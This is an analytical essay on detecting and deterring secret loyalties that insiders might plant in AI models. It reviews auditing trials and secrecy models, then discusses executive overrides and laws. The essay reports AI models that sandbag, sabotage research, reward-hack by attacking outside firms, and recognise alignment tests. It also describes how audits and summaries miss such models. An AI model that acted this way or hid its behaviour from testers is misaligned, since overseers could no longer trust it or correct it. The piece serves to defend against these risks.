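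People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first attempt. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how the company got around this in July 2025 by giving the game to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent won 13 per cent of the time and tended to fixate on its first idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents, so both figures may overstate the agents' ability.

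Searching the training data and looking inside the model were key to winning. But in AuditBench, looking inside the model was less useful than a good way of asking it questions. This may be partly because AuditBench used models trained in several different ways, and a tool that worked well on one kind often failed on another. Nobody knows which kind a model altered by a real insider would resemble.

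### What later trials found

A useful test also has to clear innocent models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which auditors examined five models, two that hid some of their abilities during tests and three that did not. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the two that hid abilities and flagged all three innocent ones. In a second phase, with 80 more person-hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two correctly, slightly fewer than they would have averaged by guessing.

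Anthropic got the opposite result a month later. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two versions not trained to do so (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). They then ran a lighter form of Anthropic's pre-release audit. The auditor, a researcher who plays a similar role in the real audits, correctly classified all five versions within two hours.

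| Trial | What the model hid | How often auditors found it | Innocent models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, human teams | Reward hacking | 3 of 4 teams | Not measured |
| Anthropic, AI agents in the same game | Reward hacking | 13% alone, 42% pooled | Not measured |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Some of its abilities | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues, human with AI agent | Nothing; it sabotaged openly | 3 of 3 models | 0 of 2 |
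| Sheshadri and colleagues, AI agent | One of 14 behaviours | 35.5% by conversation, 58.0% with the best tool | None in the trial |

The results probably differ because nobody had trained Anthropic's saboteurs to hide, while Taylor and colleagues let the people who built the models do their best to defeat the auditors. One of Anthropic's saboteurs wrote about its "hidden goal" while it was working. Taylor and colleagues note that their setup represents a malicious developer. A covert insider is closer to that case. But they studied hidden ability, which may be harder or easier to find than loyalty, and they say their trial is too small to yield a detection rate.

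A test that flagged three out of three models with no hidden loyalty would delay every release, and an insider involved in the plot could dismiss a correct warning as another false alarm.

The Anthropic trial also shows that a company can miss disloyal models if it relies on summaries. The AI agent's overall report identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had described incriminating behaviour by the other two in its notes on individual conversations, but it left this evidence out when it combined thousands of notes into the report. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations himself. If he had read only the report, two disloyal models would have passed even though nobody had tampered with the test.

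Tests can also fail because they don't include the situation in which a model misbehaves. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic trained on tasks where it could cheat. In simulations of recent security incidents, the model attacked outside companies to steal an answer key, but it appeared well behaved when no score was at stake. One of the researchers wrote that it was very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that anything was wrong, and that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard". The researchers found the bad behaviour because real incidents had shown them which situations to simulate. A company looking for an unknown loyalty wouldn't have such incidents to guide it.

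A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, as Anthropic acknowledges about its own audits. UK AISI found no sabotage of safety research by the Anthropic models it examined, but when prompted, the models could reliably tell AISI's alignment tests from ordinary use. This doesn't show that the models behaved differently during the tests, but it makes a clean result weaker evidence than it looks.

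### A short list of principals

Despite this poor record, a May 2026 essay on secretly loyal models argues that defenders have some structural advantages. One is that a loyalty must be to somebody, so testers could work through the essay's short list of about 25 high-priority principals.

A simple test is to ask the model the same question about two comparable politicians, changing only the name. If the answers consistently favour one of them, the tester investigates further. The comparison is essential because ordinary models sometimes give answers that look loyal. Knowing what to look for also helps a lot in other settings. When researchers told an Anthropic agent which behaviour to test for, its tests distinguished models with that behaviour from models without it in 88 per cent of runs. Most of its failures involved subtle or rare behaviours.

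A narrow loyalty may appear only under a condition the tester doesn't know. Lamerton and Roger found that auditors who knew the principal's name did better than those who didn't, but still missed the loyalty most of the time. To search properly, a tester has to try every name under every plausible condition. With 25 names, 200 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, that would take 100,000 conversations, or five times as many if the tester compared each name with four others. A large company could afford that, but 200 is an invented number, and nobody can write a complete list of conditions. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search too expensive even for a moderately broad list, and suggest starting with the most likely combinations.

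More tests also produce more false alarms. If the test for each name wrongly flags an innocent model 5 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, then testing 25 names will produce at least one false alarm about 72 per cent of the time. Adding every insider who might want a loyal model, which the essay puts at up to 2,000 people, would produce many more false alarms, but leaving them out would mean not testing for an engineer acting on his own behalf.

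The model could also be secretly loyal to the testers' own employers. A tester who reports to the chief executive may not feel free to investigate whether the model favours the chief executive.

The same essay suggests that defenders could practise by planting loyalties themselves and studying the traces they leave. Such practice prepares testers only for the methods they have thought of. AuditBench took a similar approach, and its results support the idea only in part. Several tools worked well on other models, but on the hardest group none beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

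### Rival companies as examiners

A person who corrupts one company's model probably hasn't corrupted its competitors' models. A government that suspected one model could therefore give the same tasks to models from three companies and look for differences. A competitor's staff could also test the suspect model. They don't answer to the managers of the company that built it, and to recruit them, the plotters would have to approach people they hardly know at a firm that would gain from exposing the plot.

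Anthropic and OpenAI set a precedent for testing between companies in early summer 2025, when they tested each other's public models (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). Each used its own in-house tests, with some of the other's external safeguards switched off. Anthropic's tests covered subjects such as flattery, self-preservation and helping with misuse, but loyalty to a particular person was not among the main subjects. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies of misbehaviour by frontier models from several developers, so testing between companies has continued in some form.

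The 2025 exercise also shows the limits of the idea. The companies used the same kind of API access that outside developers have, so they could converse with each other's models but not inspect the weights or training data. They tested public models, but the most worrying loyalty might be in an unreleased model that is helping to build the next one. Companies are unlikely to show competitors their training data, though they might show it to an independent body.

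Differences between models are also hard to interpret. Rival models disagree for many innocent reasons, since different people trained them on different data. If two models recommend one supplier and a third recommends another, the third may have a hidden loyalty, or its recommendation may be based on better information.

Cross-checking would be least useful if one company pulled far ahead, which is more likely than not according to the May 2026 essay. If that company's model designed a new training method that no rival model could understand, the rivals could still compare its answers to simple political questions with their own, but they couldn't tell whether the design contained anything that served a principal. Cross-checking could also fail if a foreign intelligence service had recruited people at several companies, since their models might share the same loyalty and therefore agree.

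### Testing old weights with new methods

Time may help the defenders more than any of this. A company can store a model's weights indefinitely, and the stored model can't get better at hiding a loyalty while testing methods improve. If new methods gave testers an independent 10 per cent chance each year of discovering a particular loyalty, they would have a 65 per cent chance of finding it within ten years. An engineer who planted the loyalty and expected to spend decades in the industry would face that risk long after losing access to the weights.

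The prospect of later discovery would deter some people more than others. A plotter who expects the model to give him lasting power within two years may not care what testers discover in the tenth year. Later discovery also comes after the harm is done. And finding out whom a model favours doesn't prove that this person arranged it. For example, xAI said that the employee who told Grok to protect Musk's reputation in February 2025 did so without being asked.

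The larger weakness is that the suspects may control the evidence. If the administrator who installed an altered model also runs the archive, he can delete the file or replace it with a clean one. A hash held outside the company would reveal a substitution, but it couldn't restore the original. Testers may also need more than the weights. If the loyalty came from a system prompt, the stored weights wouldn't contain it, and testers would need the exact instructions the model received at the time. They would also need the training data to find out how a loyalty got into the weights, and the access records to find out who put it there.

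A company could deposit copies of all these with an outside body before each release, encrypted so that the body couldn't read them alone. The plotters would then have to act before the deposit, or recruit somebody at the outside body as well. The deposit would need strong protection, because it would give thieves another copy of the weights to steal.

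## How long small groups have kept covert projects secret

Once an altered model is in use, everyone who knows about it has to stay quiet, including people who have left the company. David Robert Grimes, then at Oxford, made the best-known attempt to calculate how long a group can keep a secret.

### Grimes's formula

Grimes was interested in very large alleged plots, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumes that each person who knows a secret has the same small chance, $p$, of exposing it in any year, whether on purpose or by accident. He also assumes that a single leak ends the secret. If $N$ people know, the chance that at least one of them leaks in a given year is $1-(1-p)^N$. Grimes treats this as the average number of fatal leaks per year, so for a group of constant size the chance of exposure by year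 $t$ is

$$L(t) = 1-e^{-t\left[1-(1-p)^N\right]}$$

His lowest estimate of $p$, the chance per person per year of a leak that exposes the secret, is 0.00000409, or about four in a million. At that rate, ten people would have about a 0.02 per cent chance of exposure within five years. For groups this small, the formula is roughly $p$ multiplied by the number of people and the number of years.

The formula is unrealistic for very large groups because it never allows more than one leak a year. A secret known to everybody on Earth would still have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a year. The result also depends on the unit of time. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, counts in weeks and finds that a plot involving about 2.1 million telecoms workers would have an even chance of exposure after five weeks. Counting in years gives about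 36 weeks for the same group with almost the same $p$. This problem disappears for a group of ten.

The original paper also contained a mathematical error. Three days after publication, a reader called nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that some of its curves showed the total chance of exposure falling over time, as if an exposed secret could become secret again. Grimes had multiplied the elapsed time by the current rate of leaks, which is correct only if the rate never changes. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) adds up the changing rate instead:

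$$L(t) = 1-e^{-\int_0^t \left[1-(1-p)^{N(s)}\right]ds}$$

Suppose ten people know a secret for five years, and then five of them die. After ten years the group has accumulated 75 person-years of risk (50 plus 25). The original method would have counted only 50, because it treated the group as having five members throughout. The result for ten people over five years still holds, because that group doesn't change size in that time.

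The corrected version suits an AI company better because a plot there might well grow. If three people planted a loyalty and had to recruit one more at the start of each later year to get it into new models, they would accumulate 25 person-years of risk in five years, compared with 15 if the group stayed at three. These figures exclude the risk that someone reports the plot while being recruited.

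### Where four in a million comes from

Grimes derived $p$ from three American scandals. In 2013, Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, an NSA programme for collecting internet users' data. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis and withheld penicillin after doctors knew it worked. The third scandal concerned unreliable forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory. For each, Grimes assumed the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out, then solved the formula for $p$.

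The last two rows of this table apply his method to smaller headcounts.

| Scandal and number of people assumed to know | Years to exposure | Yearly chance per person ($p$) | Exposure of ten people within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, 30,000 | 6 | 0.000004 | 0.02% |
| Tuskegee, 6,700 | 25 | 0.000004 | 0.02% |
| FBI laboratory, 500 | 6 | 0.000245 | 1.2% |
| PRISM, 300 (invented figure) | 6 | 0.0004 | 2% |
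| FBI laboratory, 28 hair analysts only | 6 | 0.0044 | 19% |

The 30,000 people in the first row are the entire staff of the NSA. The figure for Tuskegee is a recent headcount of Public Health Service officers, because Grimes couldn't find historical numbers. He knew both figures were far too high. Overstating the number of people who knew a secret makes each of them look more discreet, and he wanted to show that enormous plots would fail even if their members were extremely good at keeping secrets.

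That was a reasonable choice for his argument about the moon landings, but it makes the 0.02 per cent figure almost useless as an estimate for a small plot. The same formula and three scandals give anything from 0.02 to 19 per cent, depending on who counts as knowing the secret.

### What the critics say

Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, complains that the headcounts are guesses and that none of the examples is a plot of 10 or 20 people. Applying the formula to a group that small therefore means extrapolating from institutions with hundreds or thousands of staff. In reply to similar complaints on the journal's website, the editor who handled the paper Robbins criticizes said that three estimates of $p$ were better than none.

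In the most detailed criticism, *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) points out that the sample contains only exposed secrets, which would make $p$ too high if many others never came out. Grimes acknowledges this possible bias but thinks his generous headcounts more than make up for it. He may be right, but nobody can check without knowing how many secrets were never exposed.

Hagen also draws on the philosopher M R. X. Dentith, who noticed that all three whistleblowers were witnesses, in the terms used earlier, and not conspirators. Snowden found out about PRISM but hadn't planned it. Peter Buxtun heard about the Tuskegee study while working for the Public Health Service, and Frederic Whitehurst reported bad science at the FBI laboratory but hadn't taken part in it. Grimes's figures are therefore weak evidence of how often conspirators confess.

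The assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret also fails in his own examples. An AT&T technician revealed in 2006 that the company was helping the NSA collect data, but little changed until Snowden leaked documents. Buxtun complained for years before a newspaper took up the Tuskegee story. Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors before the scandal came out in 1998.

The philosophy paper *Can You Keep a Secret?* calls the idea that someone would have talked "the argument from loose lips". The argument is more convincing when 400,000 people know the secret than when ten do, and Grimes suggests that secrets last mainly because few people know them. Looking at cases in more detail can help show what else matters.

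### Four secrets

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had secretly owned it and rigged many of its machines so that the agencies could read customers' messages. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, they bought the company in June 1970, and the CIA became sole owner in 1994.

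Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test. The cars met the legal limits for nitrogen oxides during the test but emitted far more on the road. The company dated the scheme to 2006 in the statement of facts that accompanied its 2017 guilty plea in the United States.

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who also owned the trading firm Alameda Research. In July 2019, FTX's programmers exempted Alameda from the rule that an account could not fall below zero, which let it spend other customers' money. Trial evidence in 2023 showed that on the day the code changed, Bankman-Fried publicly said Alameda's account was like everyone else's.

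Unlike the other three, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a lawful government programme, but it had to hide a vast amount of work. The public learned of it when the US government announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. By then, Soviet spies had been reporting on it for years.

| Case | People who knew | People who worked unknowingly | How long it lasted | How it came out |
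|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Total unknown; one board member at first, plus officials in several countries | Hundreds of employees | Nearly 50 years, from 1970 to 2020 | Journalists obtained secret CIA and BND histories |
| Volkswagen | From "a couple" of engineers to dozens | Most of about 600,000 staff | About 9 years, from 2006 to 2015 | Outside road tests, then pressure from regulators |
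| FTX | Four leaders, plus a few employees who found part of it | Several hundred staff | Just over 3 years, from 2019 to 2022 | A leaked balance sheet led to a rush of withdrawals |
| Manhattan Project | From a few dozen to more than 1,000, depending on how much they had to know | Most of about 125,000 workers at the peak | About 3 years from the public; less from the Soviet Union | The government announced it |

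Counts of the insiders are rough. The head of Volkswagen's American business told Congress in 2015 that a couple of software engineers were to blame for the emissions cheating, but New York's attorney general alleged in 2016 that dozens of employees had taken part. *Life* magazine estimated in 1945 that a few dozen people understood the whole Manhattan Project and that perhaps a thousand more knew it involved atoms. The figure of a thousand seems low, because the scientists at Los Alamos knew what they were building.

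### Keeping the workforce in the dark

Crypto AG shows how few people at a company may need to know what its products really do. *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, the Daily Herald's reprint of the Washington Post investigation, says that only one member of the new board, Sture Nyberg, knew of the CIA's involvement. The company had more than 250 employees by 1975. American code experts supplied weakened designs, and the staff built, sold and repaired the machines believing they were secure.

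The Manhattan Project divided its work so that people learned only what their own jobs required. Operators at the uranium plant in Tennessee kept dials within set limits without being told what the machines produced. Harry Truman received his first full briefing only after he became president in April 1945.

Unwitting workers can threaten a secret by doing their jobs well. Peter Frutiger, an engineer at Crypto AG, travelled to Damascus several times to deal with complaints and apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines. The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century-6* recounts that in 1977 the Americans complained that they could no longer read Syrian messages, and the company's chief executive fired Frutiger. The CIA was furious because it would rather have kept him on the payroll and quiet. Colleagues at an AI company could likewise undo a covert change without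 knowing it was there.

Even people who find out may not tell those who could act. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry, GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), found that Swiss foreign intelligence had reliable information from autumn 1993 about who owned Crypto AG. The federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but gave up without establishing who owned it. The intelligence service didn't tell the responsible minister, and the first successor to learn of the operation was the one in office at the time of the inquiry. Exposure therefore doesn't always become more likely as more people learn a secret, although Grimes's formula assumes it does.

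### Why people who knew stayed quiet

At Volkswagen, some engineers objected to the software in 2006 and took their concerns to a senior manager. According to the statement of facts, he decided to go ahead and told those at the meeting, in effect, not to get caught. Anyone who had attended and kept working on the cars then had a personal reason to keep quiet.

Shared guilt can hold a group together, but it gives the members a reason to turn on one another once an investigation begins. Three of FTX's four leaders pleaded guilty and testified against the fourth, Bankman-Fried. He was sentenced to 25 years in prison and Caroline Ellison to two years, while the other two who testified received no further prison time. Each of the three would have risked prison by confessing before the collapse, but cooperating was the safest option afterwards.

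This suggests that a company could weaken shared guilt as a reason to stay silent by promising in advance to be lenient with the first person who reports a covert change. It couldn't promise immunity from prosecution, which only the government can grant. And a plotter who trusted the company's leaders less than he trusted his accomplices might still say nothing.

Crypto AG and the Manhattan Project were legal, at least in the countries that ran them. Keeping those secrets was part of American officials' jobs, and they could go to prison for revealing them. The CIA and the BND also paid a Liechtenstein law firm an annual fee to help conceal their ownership of Crypto AG, and the German account says the fee was mainly for the firm's "silence and acceptance". An engineer working for himself can offer accomplices none of this protection, but a government that secretly wanted a loyal model might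 be able to offer all of it.

Legal protection didn't prevent leaks, however. The US Army's official history records more than 1,500 wartime cases in which information about the Manhattan Project reached unauthorised people, so by Grimes's definition the secret should have ended many times. But most of these leaks presumably revealed too little to give the project away, and wartime censors discouraged newspapers from publishing stories about atomic research.

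### What outsiders could measure

Volkswagen's secret came out because outsiders could measure its cars' emissions. In 2013 a team at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, and drove them on ordinary roads. The Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, depending on the model and route. The results appeared in May 2014, and for more than a year the company gave regulators false explanations. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed his superiors and told California officials about the software. The company formally admitted it two weeks later.

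That employee was the kind of insider Grimes had in mind, but he spoke only after outsiders had found the discrepancy. If 40 people had known for nine years, Grimes's lowest value of $p$ would give about a 0.15 per cent chance of exposure. For four people at FTX over a little more than three years, it would give about 0.005 per cent. Both secrets still came out, largely for reasons that the formula leaves out. Outside evidence may be more likely to expose small groups than their own members are, but two cases can't establish this, and we know about these two only because they were exposed.

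FTX's customers couldn't inspect its code, so they could only compare its statements with its actions. In November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported on Alameda's balance sheet, which depended heavily on a token FTX had created. A rival exchange said it would sell its holdings of the token, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX couldn't pay them all. The evidence had existed inside the company since 2019. The Wall Street Journal later reported that employees of a subsidiary had found the exemption in the code months before the collapse and raised it with management.

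Crypto AG's customers had the machines in their own offices but struggled to prove they were rigged. The devices worked, and their output looked random to anyone who didn't know how to break it. Iran was suspicious enough to arrest one of the company's salesmen in 1992, but he didn't know the machines were rigged. The Soviet Union and China suspected the company's links to the West and never bought from it.

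Switzerland, by contrast, could examine the devices it bought and influence their design. In the parliamentary inquiry's view, Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities. The company made secure versions for friendly governments and rigged ones for other countries, so testing a Swiss machine would not have shown whether Iran's were rigged.

Secrecy can also leave traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

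### The secrets missing from the record

We know about all four cases because they came out, so they show what is possible, but we can't use them to estimate how often small groups succeed. Hagen quotes the philosopher David Coady, who observed that nobody can give an example of a secret that is still intact. Because we don't know the total number of secrets, we can't calculate what share have been exposed.

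Known cases could make covert plots seem shorter than they are, because they leave out plots that are still secret. Suppose 100 small plots begin in the same year, and each has a 5 per cent chance of exposure every year. The average plot would stay secret for 20 years. After ten years, about 40 would have been exposed, on average about five years after they began, and the other 60 would still be secret. A historian who studied only the exposed plots might conclude that a typical plot lasts five years.

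Waiting longer helps reveal covert projects, but some evidence disappears in the meantime. The Swiss inquiry found that the country's intelligence service destroyed records of its dealings with foreign partners between 2011 and 2014, although the rules required it to keep them. The CIA and the BND, however, had written detailed histories of the Crypto AG operation, and without these its full extent might still be unknown. A plotter in an AI company would have no reason to write such a history.

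The Manhattan Project's spies show how long a secret can last when only one or two insiders know it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, confessed in 1950 after American and British investigators identified him from wartime Soviet messages that codebreakers had since deciphered. Investigators found the name of Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos physicist, in the same messages, but the government never charged him and the public didn't learn of his role until the 1990s. Historians identified another Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019, after his death.

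These men had passed through one of the most elaborate security systems of their time, but they only had to copy information, not alter a product.

### How a model compares

A model with millions of users seems easier to expose than a cipher machine, because anyone can question it and publish the answers. Outside testing worked in the Volkswagen case, when a small university team found nitrogen oxide emissions that the company had hidden from regulators. That team had instruments to measure the emissions and a legal limit to compare them with, but researchers testing a model have no agreed measure of how much it favours one person.

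Regulators had also tested Volkswagen's cars for years without noticing the cheating, because the software detected when a car was being tested. A model might similarly detect tests and hide its changed loyalties during them. The remedy at Volkswagen was to measure emissions during ordinary driving. For a model, the equivalent would be to check a sample of real conversations or tasks as well as prepared questions, with safeguards for users' privacy.

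The Crypto AG case shows that a large number of users may not be enough to expose a hidden flaw. The company's customers included governments with a strong interest in finding the flaw, but most could see only that the machines worked. A narrowly loyal model could also give ordinary users good answers for years, and the people it harmed might notice nothing unusual in the answers they received.

Crypto AG's two product lines suggest that outside testing could miss a covert change. A company can easily give different customers different system prompts or versions of a model, so testers might receive an unaltered one while the intended victims receive a compromised one.

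A model that only a company's own staff can use is closer to the FTX case, where outsiders had to infer what the code did from the company's finances. An internal model that gave biased advice about research might leave no comparable sign until its successors were in public use. The insiders' colleagues would be best placed to notice. At both Volkswagen and FTX, some colleagues raised concerns with managers who didn't stop the scheme. A reporting channel outside the management chain might have exposed both schemes sooner.

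The plotters may not need to stay hidden for long. The Manhattan Project had to keep the bomb secret from the public only until the government was ready to use it. Someone who altered a model to influence one election, contract or military decision might need secrecy for only a few months. Over that period, a group of three would accumulate less than one person-year of risk.

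## Executives who can override the controls

The estimates so far mostly assume that each person has only the permissions that come with their job, which understates the power of executives. A chief executive may be unable to edit a dataset or install a model, and so may be left out of a count of the people who can. But he can decide who gets those permissions and tell the people who have them what to do.

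### Five people's permissions, one person's plan

In the earlier case of a release divided among five people, a change that began in the researcher's examples needed all five sets of permissions. A researcher plotting such a change has to deceive or recruit the other four, but a chief executive can ask for the examples and give an innocent commercial reason for them. All five employees then take part without knowing the purpose. The company's calculation of its minimum group would list these five and omit the chief executive, even though only he knew the purpose.

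An executive can also choose the approvers. Suppose that 5 of a company's 50 qualified engineers would sign anything the executive asked them to. Software that picks two approvers at random would pick both from those five less than 1 per cent of the time, whereas the executive could do so every time. Random selection is therefore an easy way to defend against this, provided the executive doesn't control the software or the list of qualified engineers.

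An executive who is exempt from an approval requirement needs one fewer approver. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders often have the authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal reviews that would question it.

Executives also influence who knows what. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that separate teams work on different stages of data filtering, so that no insider understands the whole process. They concede that this concentrates power in the few people who understand it. The executive who divides up the work may well be one of those few, and everyone else will be used to not knowing what their part is for.

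### Joining and obeying

An executive can get the same permissions from employees who follow orders without knowing about the plot as from knowing accomplices. This avoids having to persuade anyone to join, and the risk that they could report the plot instead. If the plot fails, these employees can tell investigators what their boss asked them to do, but not why.

A tester who finds a request odd and decides not to ask about it hasn't joined the plot. But if he reported the request a year later, he would have to explain why he had said nothing, so he may end up protecting the plot almost as well as a member would.

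Two small hospital experiments suggest that people are less likely to obey a dangerous order when they know the subject well and can talk to colleagues. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had a stranger telephone nurses, claim to be a doctor and order twice the maximum dose printed on a drug's label. Of 22 nurses, 21 went to give it before an observer stopped them. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a similar experiment with a drug the nurses knew well, and let them talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were ready to give it.

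Neither experiment involved engineers, and the two differed in several ways, so we can't say which difference mattered most. But a data reviewer whose boss sends him a confidential dataset is more like the first group of nurses, because he can't easily tell what the examples will do and isn't allowed to discuss them with anyone. A company could make his situation more like the second group's by letting staff show any request to a colleague of their choice, even on secret projects.

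Employees' questions also help only if they reach someone outside the plot. Suppose each of the five employees has a 15 per cent chance of finding the request suspicious, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is about 56 per cent. If two-thirds of those who become suspicious report it to their manager, who passes it up to the executive, only a third of the suspicions reach anyone else. The chance that somebody outside the plot hears about it then falls to about 23 per cent.

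### Whether leaders are the greatest risk

Forethought argues that leaders within AI projects pose the greatest risk of secret loyalties. A chief executive could demand unmonitored access to the most capable models, perhaps by claiming that monitoring slows him down or creates legal liability. Forethought thinks employees would find this hard to prevent. Its argument is strongest for a future company where AI systems have replaced much of the staff.

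Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states more likely attackers than insiders, and say only that executives "warrant particular scrutiny". They worry most about executives when a company's systems suddenly become far more capable, because its leaders might then face unprecedented temptation or pressure to subvert those systems.

There are good reasons to doubt that a chief executive is more dangerous than an engineer today. Assistants, directors and journalists watch what a chief executive does. A researcher would probably remember being asked by the chief executive for a particular set of training examples, while an engineer's own edit is one of hundreds and less likely to be noticed. Many executives also haven't trained a model in years, if ever, so they need skilled staff, who are the people most likely to realise what the work is for. An executive also has a fortune and a reputation to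 lose, though this might not deter someone who expected to gain lasting power.

The comparison also depends on how well the company controls everyone else. In the earlier example of 50 engineers, the chance of at least one disloyal engineer was 4.9 per cent. For five executives, each with the same one-in-a-thousand chance of disloyalty, it is only 0.5 per cent. A two-person rule that executives can override cuts the engineers' figure to 0.12 per cent, the chance that at least two are disloyal, but leaves the executives' figure at 0.5 per cent. The executives are then about four times as large a risk as the engineers.

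Recruitment could reverse this result. In the earlier example, where every disloyal engineer tried to recruit a colleague, the chance of an unreported pair was 3.9 per cent, well above the figure for executives. Nobody knows the real values, or whether executives are more or less likely to be disloyal than engineers. But if controls bind only junior staff, executives will tend to account for a growing share of the remaining risk.

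### Checks outside the chain of command

Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many safeguards. It still expects safeguards to help, because some leaders may consider abusing their position only if an easy opportunity arises. Leaders would also find it harder to come up with an excuse for removing safeguards that barely slow down research.

A company could start by taking control of exemptions away from executives. Its board could require a committee to approve any exemption from the rules for changing a model, set an end date for it, and send a record of it to someone outside the company. This needn't slow down urgent repairs if engineers can already restore an approved version without an exemption.

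Directors can approve the wrong things, though. Banerjee and Aarne cite the energy company Enron as one precedent for concentrated power without accountability. In 1999 its board waived the company's code of conduct so that the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, could run partnerships that did business with Enron and later helped it hide losses. The board was the proper body to grant the exemption, but the directors depended on executives to tell them what it was for.

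A board may also lack the power to refuse a chief executive. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he could replace directors who opposed him. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Three of the four directors who had removed him then left the board. The dispute shows that directors may struggle to restrain a chief executive whose staff support him, though it did not involve a covert change to a model.

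External auditors can check what the directors hear. Forethought wants auditors looking for secret loyalties to see the model's internals and training data, and ideally the training code and its full history of changes. If a company refuses, Forethought's fallback is to give an internal team the deeper access and outsiders less. That arrangement is much weaker against an executive, since the internal team works for him. An auditor could also check the exemptions by comparing the list the board approved with the actions in the audit log.

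Auditors have their own reasons to please the client. In 2000 Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from its other work for Enron than from the audit.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company but for another employer, could see more than an auditor who visits once a year. An executive can't fire them or block their promotion, but may be able to end their access. Their contracts should therefore require the company to tell the board, and preferably a regulator, whenever their access is ended.

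All these people are more likely to look in the right place if an employee tells them where it is. Another of Banerjee and Aarne's precedents, the blood-testing company Theranos, shows why the employee needs someone other than management to report to. In 2014 Tyler Shultz, an employee, emailed the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, about problems with the company's tests. Her deputy replied angrily, and Shultz resigned. The following year Erika Cheung, a former colleague, wrote to the federal regulator, whose inspectors then found serious faults in the laboratory.

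### What the laws and pledges cover

None of the main laws and pledges on frontier AI is mainly about secret loyalties, but several cover part of the problem.

| Law or pledge | Legal force | Whether it reaches covert changes to a model |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Partly; companies must say how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes, including by insiders |
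| Illinois's SB 315 | Binding from January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Partly; similar duties, plus an outside audit of internal controls |
| EU code of practice, security chapter | Voluntary, but linked to a binding law | Partly; it covers insiders who could alter unreleased weights |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Only if companies apply its controls to such changes |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's evaluator pledges | Voluntary, though OpenAI has since signed agreements | Possibly, if the evaluators look for them |

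California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This requirement is unusually relevant here because it covers insiders and changes to the weights, as well as theft by hackers.

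However, the Californian wording, unlike Banerjee and Aarne's definition of integrity, doesn't mention secret changes, so a company could argue that a change its chief executive approved was authorised. The wording also refers only to weights, so it doesn't clearly cover a system prompt.

SB 53 is also mainly about catastrophes. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A model that quietly steered government contracts towards one company would probably not meet this definition, which also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

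The duty to report incidents is similarly narrow. An unauthorised change to the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so a company that discovered a planted loyalty before anyone was hurt might not have to tell the state. It also counts as an incident when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A broadly loyal model might deceive its developer in this way, and the company might then have to report it.

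The law's most useful constraint on an executive may be the duty to comply with the company's published framework. If a company promises in its framework that two people will approve every change to a model's weights, an executive who secretly waives the rule puts the company in breach of state law. A false statement about compliance can be a further breach. But the duty also gives companies a reason to promise less, or to write an exemption for the executive into the framework.

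The penalties are small, and the company pays them, not the executive. Only the state's attorney general can seek them, and they can't exceed $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face them.

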